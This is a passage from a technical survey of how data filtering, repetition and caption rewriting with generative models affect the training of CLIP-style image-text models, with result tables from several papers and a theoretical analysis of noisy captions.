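These thresholds come from one pool and one batch size. If the half-life grows with the number of pairs, a filter that keeps a tenth of a much larger pool should remain useful for more than 35 passes. The 128-million-pair results therefore don't show when a filter for billions of pairs becomes too strict.

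A Google experiment tested repetition at that scale. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, collected 100 billion pairs in many languages. They removed harmful images and personal information but did not filter for quality. They then trained models on 100 billion examples, drawn from the full set or repeated from random subsets. These are their results for a ViT-L image encoder:

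| Training data | ImageNet | Country of a household photo | Image-to-caption R@1, Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion pairs, 100 passes | 68.8 | 36.4 | 3.9 |
| 10 billion pairs, 10 passes | 70.3 | 35.9 | 23.3 |
| 100 billion pairs, 1 pass | 71.5 | 41.7 | 30.3 |

Even a hundred passes over the same data lowered ImageNet accuracy by fewer than three points, but retrieval in Telugu almost failed. A random billion pairs contains a huge number of different dogs and cars, but far fewer examples from any one small language. A single half-life for the whole dataset hides this difference, and a scaling law fitted to ImageNet error would underestimate how much repetition hurts performance on rare subjects.

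### What filters remove besides mismatches

A filter can discard correct pairs because of their language or subject. In *No Filter*, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of language by training SigLIP models on three versions of Google's web data: English pairs only, pairs in all languages, and all pairs with the captions machine-translated into English. They trained each model for 10 billion examples.

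| Test | English only | All languages | All, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| MS-COCO, image-to-caption R@1 | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| Naming landmarks worldwide | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Naming household items | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Country of a photo, 25 examples per country | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |

The English filter helps on the two most popular benchmarks and hurts on the others. In one example, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for Toronto's CN Tower.

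The household photos come from Dollar Street, a collection that records each family's monthly income. The English-only model named 29.9% of items correctly in the poorest group of homes and 62.4% in the richest. Training on translated worldwide data shrank this gap from 32.5 to 27.4 percentage points. Translation changes only the text, so the English filter removes at least some visual knowledge of other places.

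This filter selected pairs by language rather than by how well image and caption matched, but scoring pairs with CLIP has a similar effect. Even with an English caption, CLIP cannot recognise a correct match if it has never learned the dish or building that the caption names. Pouget and colleagues also scored their pairs with a model trained on worldwide data and removed about 60% of them, but the differences between English and worldwide data remained.

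Wang and colleagues compared 5 billion English pairs selected by a CLIP filter, OpenAI's ViT-L/14, with an equally large random sample of unfiltered English pairs. Neither language nor the number of repeats can therefore explain the differences in results. The cultural score averages six tests of recognising objects, landmarks and places from around the world.

| Examples seen | ImageNet, unfiltered | ImageNet, CLIP filter | Cultural score, unfiltered | Cultural score, CLIP filter |
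|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 65.3 | 68.8 | 39.2 | 38.4 |
| 5 billion | 71.8 | 73.2 | 45.3 | 42.0 |
| 10 billion | 73.3 | 74.9 | 47.6 | 43.1 |
| 20 billion | 73.9 | 75.6 | 47.7 | 44.8 |
| 30 billion | 75.7 | 76.1 | 50.5 | 45.0 |

The filtered model's lead on ImageNet shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4, while its deficit on the cultural score grew from 0.8 to 5.5. The ImageNet lead stayed near 1.5 points from 5 billion to 20 billion examples, and much of the final drop came from a sudden improvement in the unfiltered model. This appears to be a single training run, so the final 0.4 may be partly due to chance. The cultural deficit is more reliable because it was at least 2.9 points at every stage after the first.

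The average also combines large and small losses. At 30 billion examples, the filter lowered scores by 8 to 10 points on the three tests of identifying where a photo was taken, but by only 1 to 2 points on tests of naming objects and landmarks.

Leaving everything in is also a problem because a few common subjects dominate the web. *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects training data worldwide, whereas earlier curation methods were designed for English. Meta (2025) says about 60% of the web is non-English and notes that earlier multilingual CLIP models tended to do worse than English-only ones, as the ImageNet row in the language comparison also shows.

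Chuang and colleagues argue that filtering with a teacher model is unnecessary, but that the raw distribution would produce a bad model. They use a list of concepts to balance common subjects against rare ones. OpenAI had done something similar for CLIP, with a limit of 20,000 pairs per concept. Balancing addresses a different problem from the CLIP score. It protects rare subjects but doesn't check whether an image matches its text, so mismatched pairs can still get through.

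### A result from language models

The strongest recent case against filtering comes from text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained language models either on 670 million tokens (words or parts of words) from Common Crawl or on the 2% to 50% that remained after one of five standard filters. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the raw text eventually gave a lower prediction error than all five filtered sets, even though the test texts came from cleaner sources. For a model with 15 million parameters, the raw text showed no sign of overtaking four of the five filtered sets.

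Large models even benefited from some deliberately bad text. The team shuffled the words within documents, which destroys the grammar but preserves which words occur together, and added twice as much of this text as there was original text. After enough training, the 330-million-parameter model did better with the shuffled documents than without them.

The computation needed for raw text to overtake filtered text grows quickly with the amount of data. For a model with a billion parameters and a pool of 670 million tokens, the raw text overtook RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13%, after about one pass. It took about three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that it would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They expect filtering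 to remain important when computation is limited.

These experiments included no images, and the explanation only partly carries over to image-text pairs. A large language model can recognise junk from the preceding words. After a string of random letters, it learns to predict more random letters, which need not affect its predictions after a normal sentence. Mohri and colleagues expect real harm from text that looks normal but is wrong, such as many repetitions of "The capital of France is Copenhagen". In a small check of Common Crawl, they found much less text contradicting correct answers than supporting them.

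A mismatched caption is closer to the Copenhagen example. A beach photo with a slogan looks like any other beach photo, so nothing in the image tells the model that the text will be wrong. Their theoretical model shows why this matters. Suppose the share of correct labels among training examples similar to a test case is $P$, and a filter keeps a fraction $t$ of the correct ones and $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of correct labels then becomes

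$$P' = \frac{Pt}{Pt+(1-P)f}$$

If half the captions are correct and the filter keeps 90% of the correct ones ($t$) and 30% of the wrong ones ($f$), the share of correct captions after filtering, $P'$, is 0.75. Collecting more raw data without filtering would leave the share at one half. Filtering raises the share whenever $f$ is smaller than $t$, but a very strict filter may discard nearly every correct example of a rare subject, making $t$ almost zero for that subject.

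Wrong captions harm contrastive training less than this model would imply, as long as they are random, because their effects largely cancel out. The argument for raw data is also stronger for other kinds of text that filters remove, such as captions in another language or lists of keywords, because they can be identified from the text alone.

Two image-text experiments come close to testing the same claim. In Goyal and colleagues' experiment, training on the raw pool overtook training on filtered data, but the filter kept only a tenth of the pairs, and looser filters had also improved relative to it by then. In Wang and colleagues' equal-sized comparison, the CLIP filter was still slightly ahead on ImageNet after 30 billion examples. These results support loosening filters for longer runs, but do not yet support removing them entirely for standard benchmarks.

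### Which budgets and tasks favour a filter

On standard English tests, the best argument for filtering is that it saves computation. In the equal-sized comparison, the filtered model reached 73.2% on ImageNet after 5 billion examples, while the unfiltered one needed 10 billion to reach 73.3%. Repetition is also a minor concern if the pool is large enough. Keeping the best tenth of 100 billion raw pairs leaves 10 billion, and training on 30 billion examples would go through them only three times.

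On the cultural tests, by contrast, the unfiltered model did better. It scored 45.3% after 5 billion examples, slightly more than the filtered model scored after 30 billion. Filtering wastes computation here because extra passes over the filtered data cannot replace the photos that the filter removed.

A pool can also have many pairs in one language and few in another. Telugu pages supplied 0.036% of the 100 billion pairs, or about 36 million. A filter that kept a tenth of them would leave only 3.6 million, so a cut-off that is harmless for English could be much too strict for Telugu. Wang and colleagues instead raised the share of each of seven languages with few pairs to 1%. With the full dataset, image-to-caption R@1 for Swahili rose from 20.5% to 34.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 71.2%.

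Training order can also reduce the conflict between the two kinds of test. Pouget and colleagues trained a model on translated worldwide data for the first five sixths of the run and on English data for the rest. Compared with the English-only model, it scored practically the same on ImageNet, at 70.3%, and about two points higher on landmarks, at 45.9%. The reverse order, with English data for the first five sixths, gave a similar landmark score, 46.2%, but only 68.5% on ImageNet.

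## Rewriting captions with generative models

Keeping only the top 30% of a pool by CLIP score discards many good photos that have bad captions. Recaptioning keeps the image and replaces or supplements its text with a caption from a generative model. A beach photo that came with "share some with your friends!" might get "waves on an empty beach" instead. Generated captions can also describe things that web captions almost always leave out, which filtering existing pairs cannot do.

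### BLIP's captioner and filter

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, combined a model that writes captions with a second one that checks them. BLIP can compare the vectors of an image and a text, as CLIP does. It can also process the two together to judge whether they match, and it can write a caption for an image. The team used these abilities to clean the model's own training data:

1. They trained BLIP on 14 million images, most of them with web text and the rest with human captions.
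2. They trained one copy further on MS-COCO to write captions (the captioner) and another copy to judge whether a text fits an image (the filter).
3. The captioner wrote one caption for every web image.
4. The filter judged both the found text and the generated caption, and removed whatever it considered a mismatch.
5. They trained a new model on the remaining pairs and the human captions.

An image can therefore keep its original text, its generated caption, both or neither. For one picture in the paper, the original text was "from bridge near my house" and the generated caption was "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset".

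On Flickr30K, without training on that dataset, caption-to-image R@1 was 82.1% with the original web text. One module alone raised it to 82.8%, the other alone to 83.6%, and both together to 84.9%. Adding 115 million more web images with their original text raised it only to 83.6%, so rewriting the captions of 14 million images helped slightly more than using nine times as many images.

Varied captions worked better than predictable ones. Nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the more probable ones, gave the R@1 of 84.9%, while beam search, which looks for the most probable caption, gave 83.1%. The model apparently learned more from the sampled captions, even though the filter rejected more of them (25%, compared with 19% for beam search).

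Using separate models for the captioner and the filter also helped. When they shared parameters, the filter rejected only 8% of captions and R@1 fell to 83.7%, presumably because the filter made the same mistakes as the captioner. However, BLIP uses other losses besides the contrastive one, so its gains may not carry over to CLIP.

### Rewording the found text and fusing it with a description

Rewording the original captions with a text-only language model takes less compute. Fan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) call this method LaCLIP in *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites*. They gave LLaMA, an open language model, three examples of reworded captions followed by the caption to reword. They did this with four sets of examples, from two chatbots, human writers and MS-COCO, to produce four new versions of every caption. Each time an image comes up in training, LaCLIP pairs it with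 the original caption or one of the four new versions, chosen at random.

| Training data | ImageNet, found text | ImageNet, with rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 15.8 | 21.5 |
| CC12M | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| RedCaps (posts from Reddit) | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| LAION-400M | 67.0 | 69.3 |

The improvement comes from variety, since rewording adds no information about the image. On CC12M, synonym swaps and similar edits reached 41.2%, a single LLaMA version of each caption gave about 45%, and all four gave 48.4%. Rewording does not repair mismatches, though, because a slogan under a beach photo is only replaced with another slogan.

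Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VeCLIP*, therefore start from the image. LLaVA, a model that can answer questions about pictures, describes the image in fewer than 20 words without seeing the found text. A language model called Vicuna then merges this description with the found text. Here are the captions for one of the paper's images, with the generated one reconstructed from the fused one:

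| Kind of text | Caption |
|---|---|
| Found | "112 Lafayette Dr." |
| Reworded | "112 Lafayette Drive" |
| Generated | a house with a white roof, surrounded by a garden |
| Fused | "…house with a white roof …, surrounded by a garden at 112 Lafayette Dr." |

The fused caption keeps the address and adds what the photo shows. To see which kind of text works best, the team trained CLIP models on 12 million web images with different captions. ImageNetV2 is a newer test set with the same classes as ImageNet.

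| Training text | MS-COCO, image-to-caption R@1 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 22.6 | 25.9 |
| Generated | 40.1 | 14.7 |
| Fused | 46.8 | 18.4 |
| Found or fused, at random | 46.0 | 32.4 |

(The paper's figure for generated captions on ImageNet itself, 7.29%, is probably a misprint, because models normally do better on ImageNet than on ImageNetV2.)

Generated and fused captions greatly improved retrieval but made classification worse than found text did. Alternating between found and fused text kept nearly all of the retrieval gain and also gave the best classification result. VeCLIP uses this mixture, and its advantage over found text changes with the size of the dataset:

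| Pairs | MS-COCO, found text | MS-COCO, VeCLIP | ImageNet, found text | ImageNet, VeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 5.5 | 22.3 | 8.3 | 16.0 |
| 12 million | 24.5 | 47.8 | 31.6 | 38.1 |
| 100 million | 47.2 | 64.8 | 58.6 | 60.8 |
| 200 million | 52.2 | 67.2 | 63.7 | 64.6 |

The paper reports an ImageNet gain of 10.5 points for 3 million pairs, but the baseline seems to come from the MS-COCO column by mistake. Its other tables give a baseline of 8.3%, which makes the gain 7.7 points. At 200 million pairs, the ImageNet gain shrinks to less than one point, while retrieval still improves by 15 points.

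Recaptioning also works alongside filtering. A ViT-B/16 model trained on data from Fang and colleagues' filter (DFN) had an image-to-caption R@1 of 63.0% on MS-COCO. Adding VeCLIP's captioned data raised this to 66.3% and left ImageNet accuracy at 76.2%.

### Turning speech into captions

Narrated video gives a language model more information than a caption like "112 Lafayette Dr." does. *HowToCaption* (2023) describes a method for turning the subtitles of instructional videos into written captions. A single subtitle line is often a fragment, so the method groups consecutive lines, with their timestamps, into longer blocks. A language model then uses each block to write captions for what the video plausibly shows and predicts a timestamp for each caption. For example, the fragments "so now I'm just gonna" and "go over this with the fine paper" could become "a man sands a board with fine sandpaper".

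Rewriting the speech as captions changes its style and fills in context, but it doesn't fix the timing. If the woodworker explains the sanding ten seconds before starting, a caption written from the speech alone is also ten seconds early. The captions must then be aligned with the video in a separate step. MIL-NCE, by contrast, leaves the speech as it is.

### Mixing found and generated captions in DataComp

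Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, tested recaptioning on DataComp's raw pools. They captioned the images with BLIP2, BLIP's successor, and compared many ways of choosing between found and generated text. This table shows the best result at each scale, which does not always come from the same selection:

| Pool | ImageNet, found text only | ImageNet, with generated captions | 38-task average, found text only | 38-task average, with generated captions |
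|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8 million | 5.1 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 20.3 |
| 128 million | 29.7 | 31.7 | 32.8 | 37.6 |
| 1.28 billion | 63.1 | 64.3 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

For ImageNet, the best mix at the middle scale keeps the original captions for the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores. It adds the other images with generated captions if these pass the same CLIP-score threshold. About half do, so the training set grows from 38 million pairs to 84 million. Keeping every generated caption instead lowered ImageNet accuracy from 31.7% to 29.7%.

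Recaptioning could replace filtering at the middle scale but not at the largest. With 128 million images, training on generated captions for the whole pool gave 28.1% on ImageNet, slightly more than the 27.3% from the top 30% of pairs with their original captions. With 1.28 billion images, generated captions gave 48.7% and the filtered original pairs gave 57.8%. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because generated captions add less new wording as the pool grows, and because some images aren't useful for training even with better captions. At the largest scale, the best ImageNet result also required choosing images that resemble ImageNet's.

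To isolate the effect of the text, the team took the top 30% of found pairs at the middle scale and replaced only the captions. ImageNet accuracy fell from 27.3% to 26.1%, but the 38-task average rose from 32.8% to 34.6%. Retrieval on Flickr30K and MS-COCO improved by more than half. Part of the retrieval improvement may come from caption style, because BLIP2's training data included MS-COCO and the captions it generates probably resemble those in the test.

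### Why a better captioner can produce worse training data

CIDEr, the usual measure of a captioner, compares its captions with human-written ones for the same images. Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on captions that several models produced before and after further training on MS-COCO. CoCa is another captioning model. Variety is the number of different three-word sequences in a million captions, and the Flickr30K column averages R@1 over both retrieval directions.

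| Captioner | CIDEr | Variety | ImageNet | Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP2 | 80.6 | 2.7 million | 28.1 | 50.7 |
| BLIP2, trained further on MS-COCO | 119.7 | 2.0 million | 22.7 | 54.9 |
| CoCa | 0.354 | 4.5 million | 32.1 | 39.5 |
| CoCa, trained further on MS-COCO | 106.5 | 1.8 million | 25.2 | 54.2 |

The 0.354 may be on a different scale from the other scores, but it is the lowest either way, so the captioner with the worst CIDEr score produced the best training data for ImageNet. Further training on MS-COCO raised CIDEr and improved retrieval but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 5 to 7 points.

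Nguyen and colleagues blame the loss of variety, and another of their experiments supports this. When they lowered BLIP2's sampling temperature from 0.75 to 0.5, which made its word choices more predictable, ImageNet accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.2%.

The captions also differ in content. For a photo of a used car, the original BLIP2 produced "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale", while the version trained on MS-COCO produced "a blue mercedes benz car parked in a parking lot next to yellow cars". The second is a better description by human standards, but it omits the car's model. A captioner trained only on web text often imitates that text, including the product names, and ImageNet tests many narrow categories. Variety and names probably both matter, but the table cannot separate their effects.

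The CLIP similarity between the image and the generated caption was a more useful guide than CIDEr. It needs no human captions, and it fell for both models after the further training.

### A billion new captions

Li, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, wrote new captions for DataComp-1B, which had already been filtered with CLIP. They built a captioner from LLaVA and the eight-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-3, and used it to describe about 1.3 billion images in detail. The new captions average 49 words, compared with 10 for the original captions.

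The evidence that the new captions fit the images better is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports that LongCLIP, a version of CLIP for long texts, scores the new captions at 89.91 and the old ones at 10.09, and calls this nearly nine times higher. But the two scores add up to 100, as do those from ordinary CLIP (49.57 for the new captions and 50.43 for the old), so they look like shares in a head-to-head comparison rather than similarities. The new captions do much better than the old ones under LongCLIP and about the same under ordinary CLIP. GPT-4V rated the new captions at 4.14 and the old ones at 3.71 on a scale of 1 to 5 that combines fluency and fit.

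In training, the team drew the found caption with a set probability and the generated one otherwise:

| Share of found captions | ImageNet | MS-COCO, image-to-caption R@1 | MS-COCO, caption-to-image R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 53.0 | 34.1 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 60.9 | 40.5 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 61.9 | 42.7 |
| 80% | 69.2 | 61.5 | 42.2 |
| 100% | 69.7 | 57.3 | 37.7 |

Generated captions alone gave worse results than found captions alone on every test, even retrieval. But replacing a fifth of the found captions improved MS-COCO retrieval by more than four points and lowered the ImageNet score by half a point. The trade-off was similar for a smaller and a larger model. A bigger text encoder raised the scores further, but the paper reports no results for it with found captions alone, so that gain may be unrelated to the generated captions.

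One explanation for why generated captions alone do so badly on ImageNet is that they leave out names given in the original text. For a bird photo with the text "Western Kingbird", the captioner described a small gray and yellow bird with a black beak, and a model trained on that caption cannot learn the species' name from it.

Lost names can't fully explain the low ImageNet accuracy. Joining the found and generated text into one long caption kept every name, but accuracy was only 43.3%. A long caption gives the model many other ways to recognise the right image, so it has less need to learn the name. The model also never trains on short texts like the ones in the ImageNet test.

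Shortening the captions doesn't solve the problem either. Lai and colleagues reduced their fused captions to "a photo of" followed by a list of the nouns, and ImageNet results were still worse than with found text. They suspect that the captions were too uniform. Mixing found and generated captions works, presumably because the found ones are short and varied and contain names, and the generated ones describe what the image shows.

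### How cleaner text separates features

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Learning with Data Misalignment*, analyse why new captions help. In their model, an image $x$ and a text $y$ are noisy mixtures of $d$ possible features:

$$x = Mz_x + \xi_x, \qquad y = Hz_y + \xi_y$$

Columns $M_j$ and $H_j$ represent feature $j$ in images and text, respectively. The vectors $z_x$ and $z_y$ record which few features are present in the image and the text, respectively. In a small set of clean pairs, the two vectors are identical. In the much larger web set, the text omits any given feature of the image with probability $C$ and mentions any given feature absent from the image with the same probability.

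Each encoder has one layer of neurons. An image neuron with weights $w$ outputs zero unless the dot product of $w$ and $x$ exceeds a threshold in size, which lets it ignore weak noise. The paper proves that after training on the web pairs, the weights of every neuron have the form

$$w \approx a\,M_j + a'M_{j'}$$

where $a$ and $a'$ are of similar size. The neuron reacts to both features, so the model has trouble telling them apart.

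A simplified linear calculation with two features shows where the mixture comes from. Suppose captions of beach photos mention a hotel instead of the beach with probability $C$, and captions of hotel photos mention the beach instead of the hotel equally often. The average relation between image features and text features is then proportional to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-C & C\\ C & 1-C\end{pmatrix}$$

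The strongest direction of this matrix is the sum of the two features, with strength 1. The difference between them, which the model needs to distinguish beaches from hotels, has a strength of only $1-2C$, or 0.4 at $C$ = 0.3. With correct captions, both directions have a strength of 1, so neither is favoured.

Sun and colleagues then train a simple captioner on the clean pairs and use it to rewrite the web captions. A generated caption replaces the original if it is more similar to the image. They prove that the chance of a missing or wrong feature in a new caption falls to order $1/d$. Each neuron trained on the new captions responds mainly to a single feature. As $d$ grows, the error rate in zero-shot classification goes to zero for the model trained on the new captions but stays constant for the model trained on the web captions.

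In their simulation with 50 features, the new captions led to separate neurons for nearly all features up to $C$ = 0.3. At 0.35, this separation failed even with recaptioning.

They also cite LaCLIP's better results as support, but those results do not test the theory, because LaCLIP only rewords the found text and never checks it against the image. A more relevant experiment shuffled captions and retrained the last text layer of a CLIP model. More shuffling made the weights of different neurons more alike, as the theory would suggest.

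The theory assumes that the clean pairs cover every feature, so its captioner learns all of them, and a model trained mostly on generated captions should succeed. Real captioners miss some features. For example, they can't identify every bird species. This is why Li, Tu and colleagues instead saw ImageNet accuracy fall by almost half when they trained mostly on generated captions.

### Lost names and invented details

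Some facts are not visible in an image. In one example from the BLIP paper, the web text says that a castle dates from 1180, while the captioner describes the same image as "a large building with a lot of windows on it". A better captioner would at least recognise a castle, but it could supply the date only if it identified which one. All the results here come from captioners of 2022 to 2024, and today's should lose fewer names.

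Rewriting captions seems to hurt recognition of specific people most. Lai and colleagues tested whether a model could use one photo of an actor to find others of the same person. With 200 million training pairs, the score was 56.5 with web captions and 48.5 with VeCLIP's mixture, even though half of the mixture was still web captions. Web captions often name the actor, while generated ones are more likely to mention "a man in a suit". Scores for landmarks hardly changed, and the score for matching sketches of the same kind of object rose from 46.0 to 56.5.

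If a captioner always leaves something out, the theorem by Cai and colleagues implies that the encoders will not learn it. Mixing in found text means that only some captions omit it, but names still become rarer relative to common words such as "bird". Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, prove for a simplified transformer that neurons learn a feature more weakly the rarer it is relative to the most common one. Their model has a single encoder, so the result is only suggestive for image-text pretraining.

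Generative models also add unsupported details. LLaMA reworded "man driving a car through the mountains" to describe the man as "confidently navigating a winding mountain road with breathtaking views", although it had no information about whether the road was winding. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, an aerial photo of a house came with an address on SW 126th Street, and BLIP2 captioned it with a different address in Palm Beach.

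If a captioner invents a different address for each photo, it probably does little harm, because random errors tend to cancel out. Repeated errors are the greater risk when one captioner writes all the captions. People make different mistakes in their alt-text, but a captioner that mistakes one kind of bird for another does so in every photo, and the model learns the error. A filter catches this only if it can distinguish the two birds. A more cautious option is to keep the original text and use the generated caption partly to decide how much weight that text gets, as Yang and colleagues do in ALIP.

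### The cost of captioning

Generating a caption takes much more computation than scoring one. On a single A100 GPU, Nguyen and colleagues could score 490 pairs per second with CLIP but caption only 75 images per second with BLIP2. Captioning the pool of 1.28 billion images took 4,740 GPU-hours, about five times the 960 needed to train a model on it once.

Captioning takes less compute relative to training when the model being trained is larger. At the same speed, captioning DataComp's full pool of 12.8 billion images would take about 47,000 GPU-hours, compared with 40,000 for one training run at that scale. Many later runs can also reuse the captions, and images that keep their original text don't need new ones.

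Rewording does not necessarily take less compute. Fan and colleagues needed seven hours on eight A100s to reword Conceptual Captions once. At that rate, rewording the 340 million pairs they used from LAION-400M four times would take more than 20,000 GPU-hours, for a gain of 2.3 points on ImageNet.
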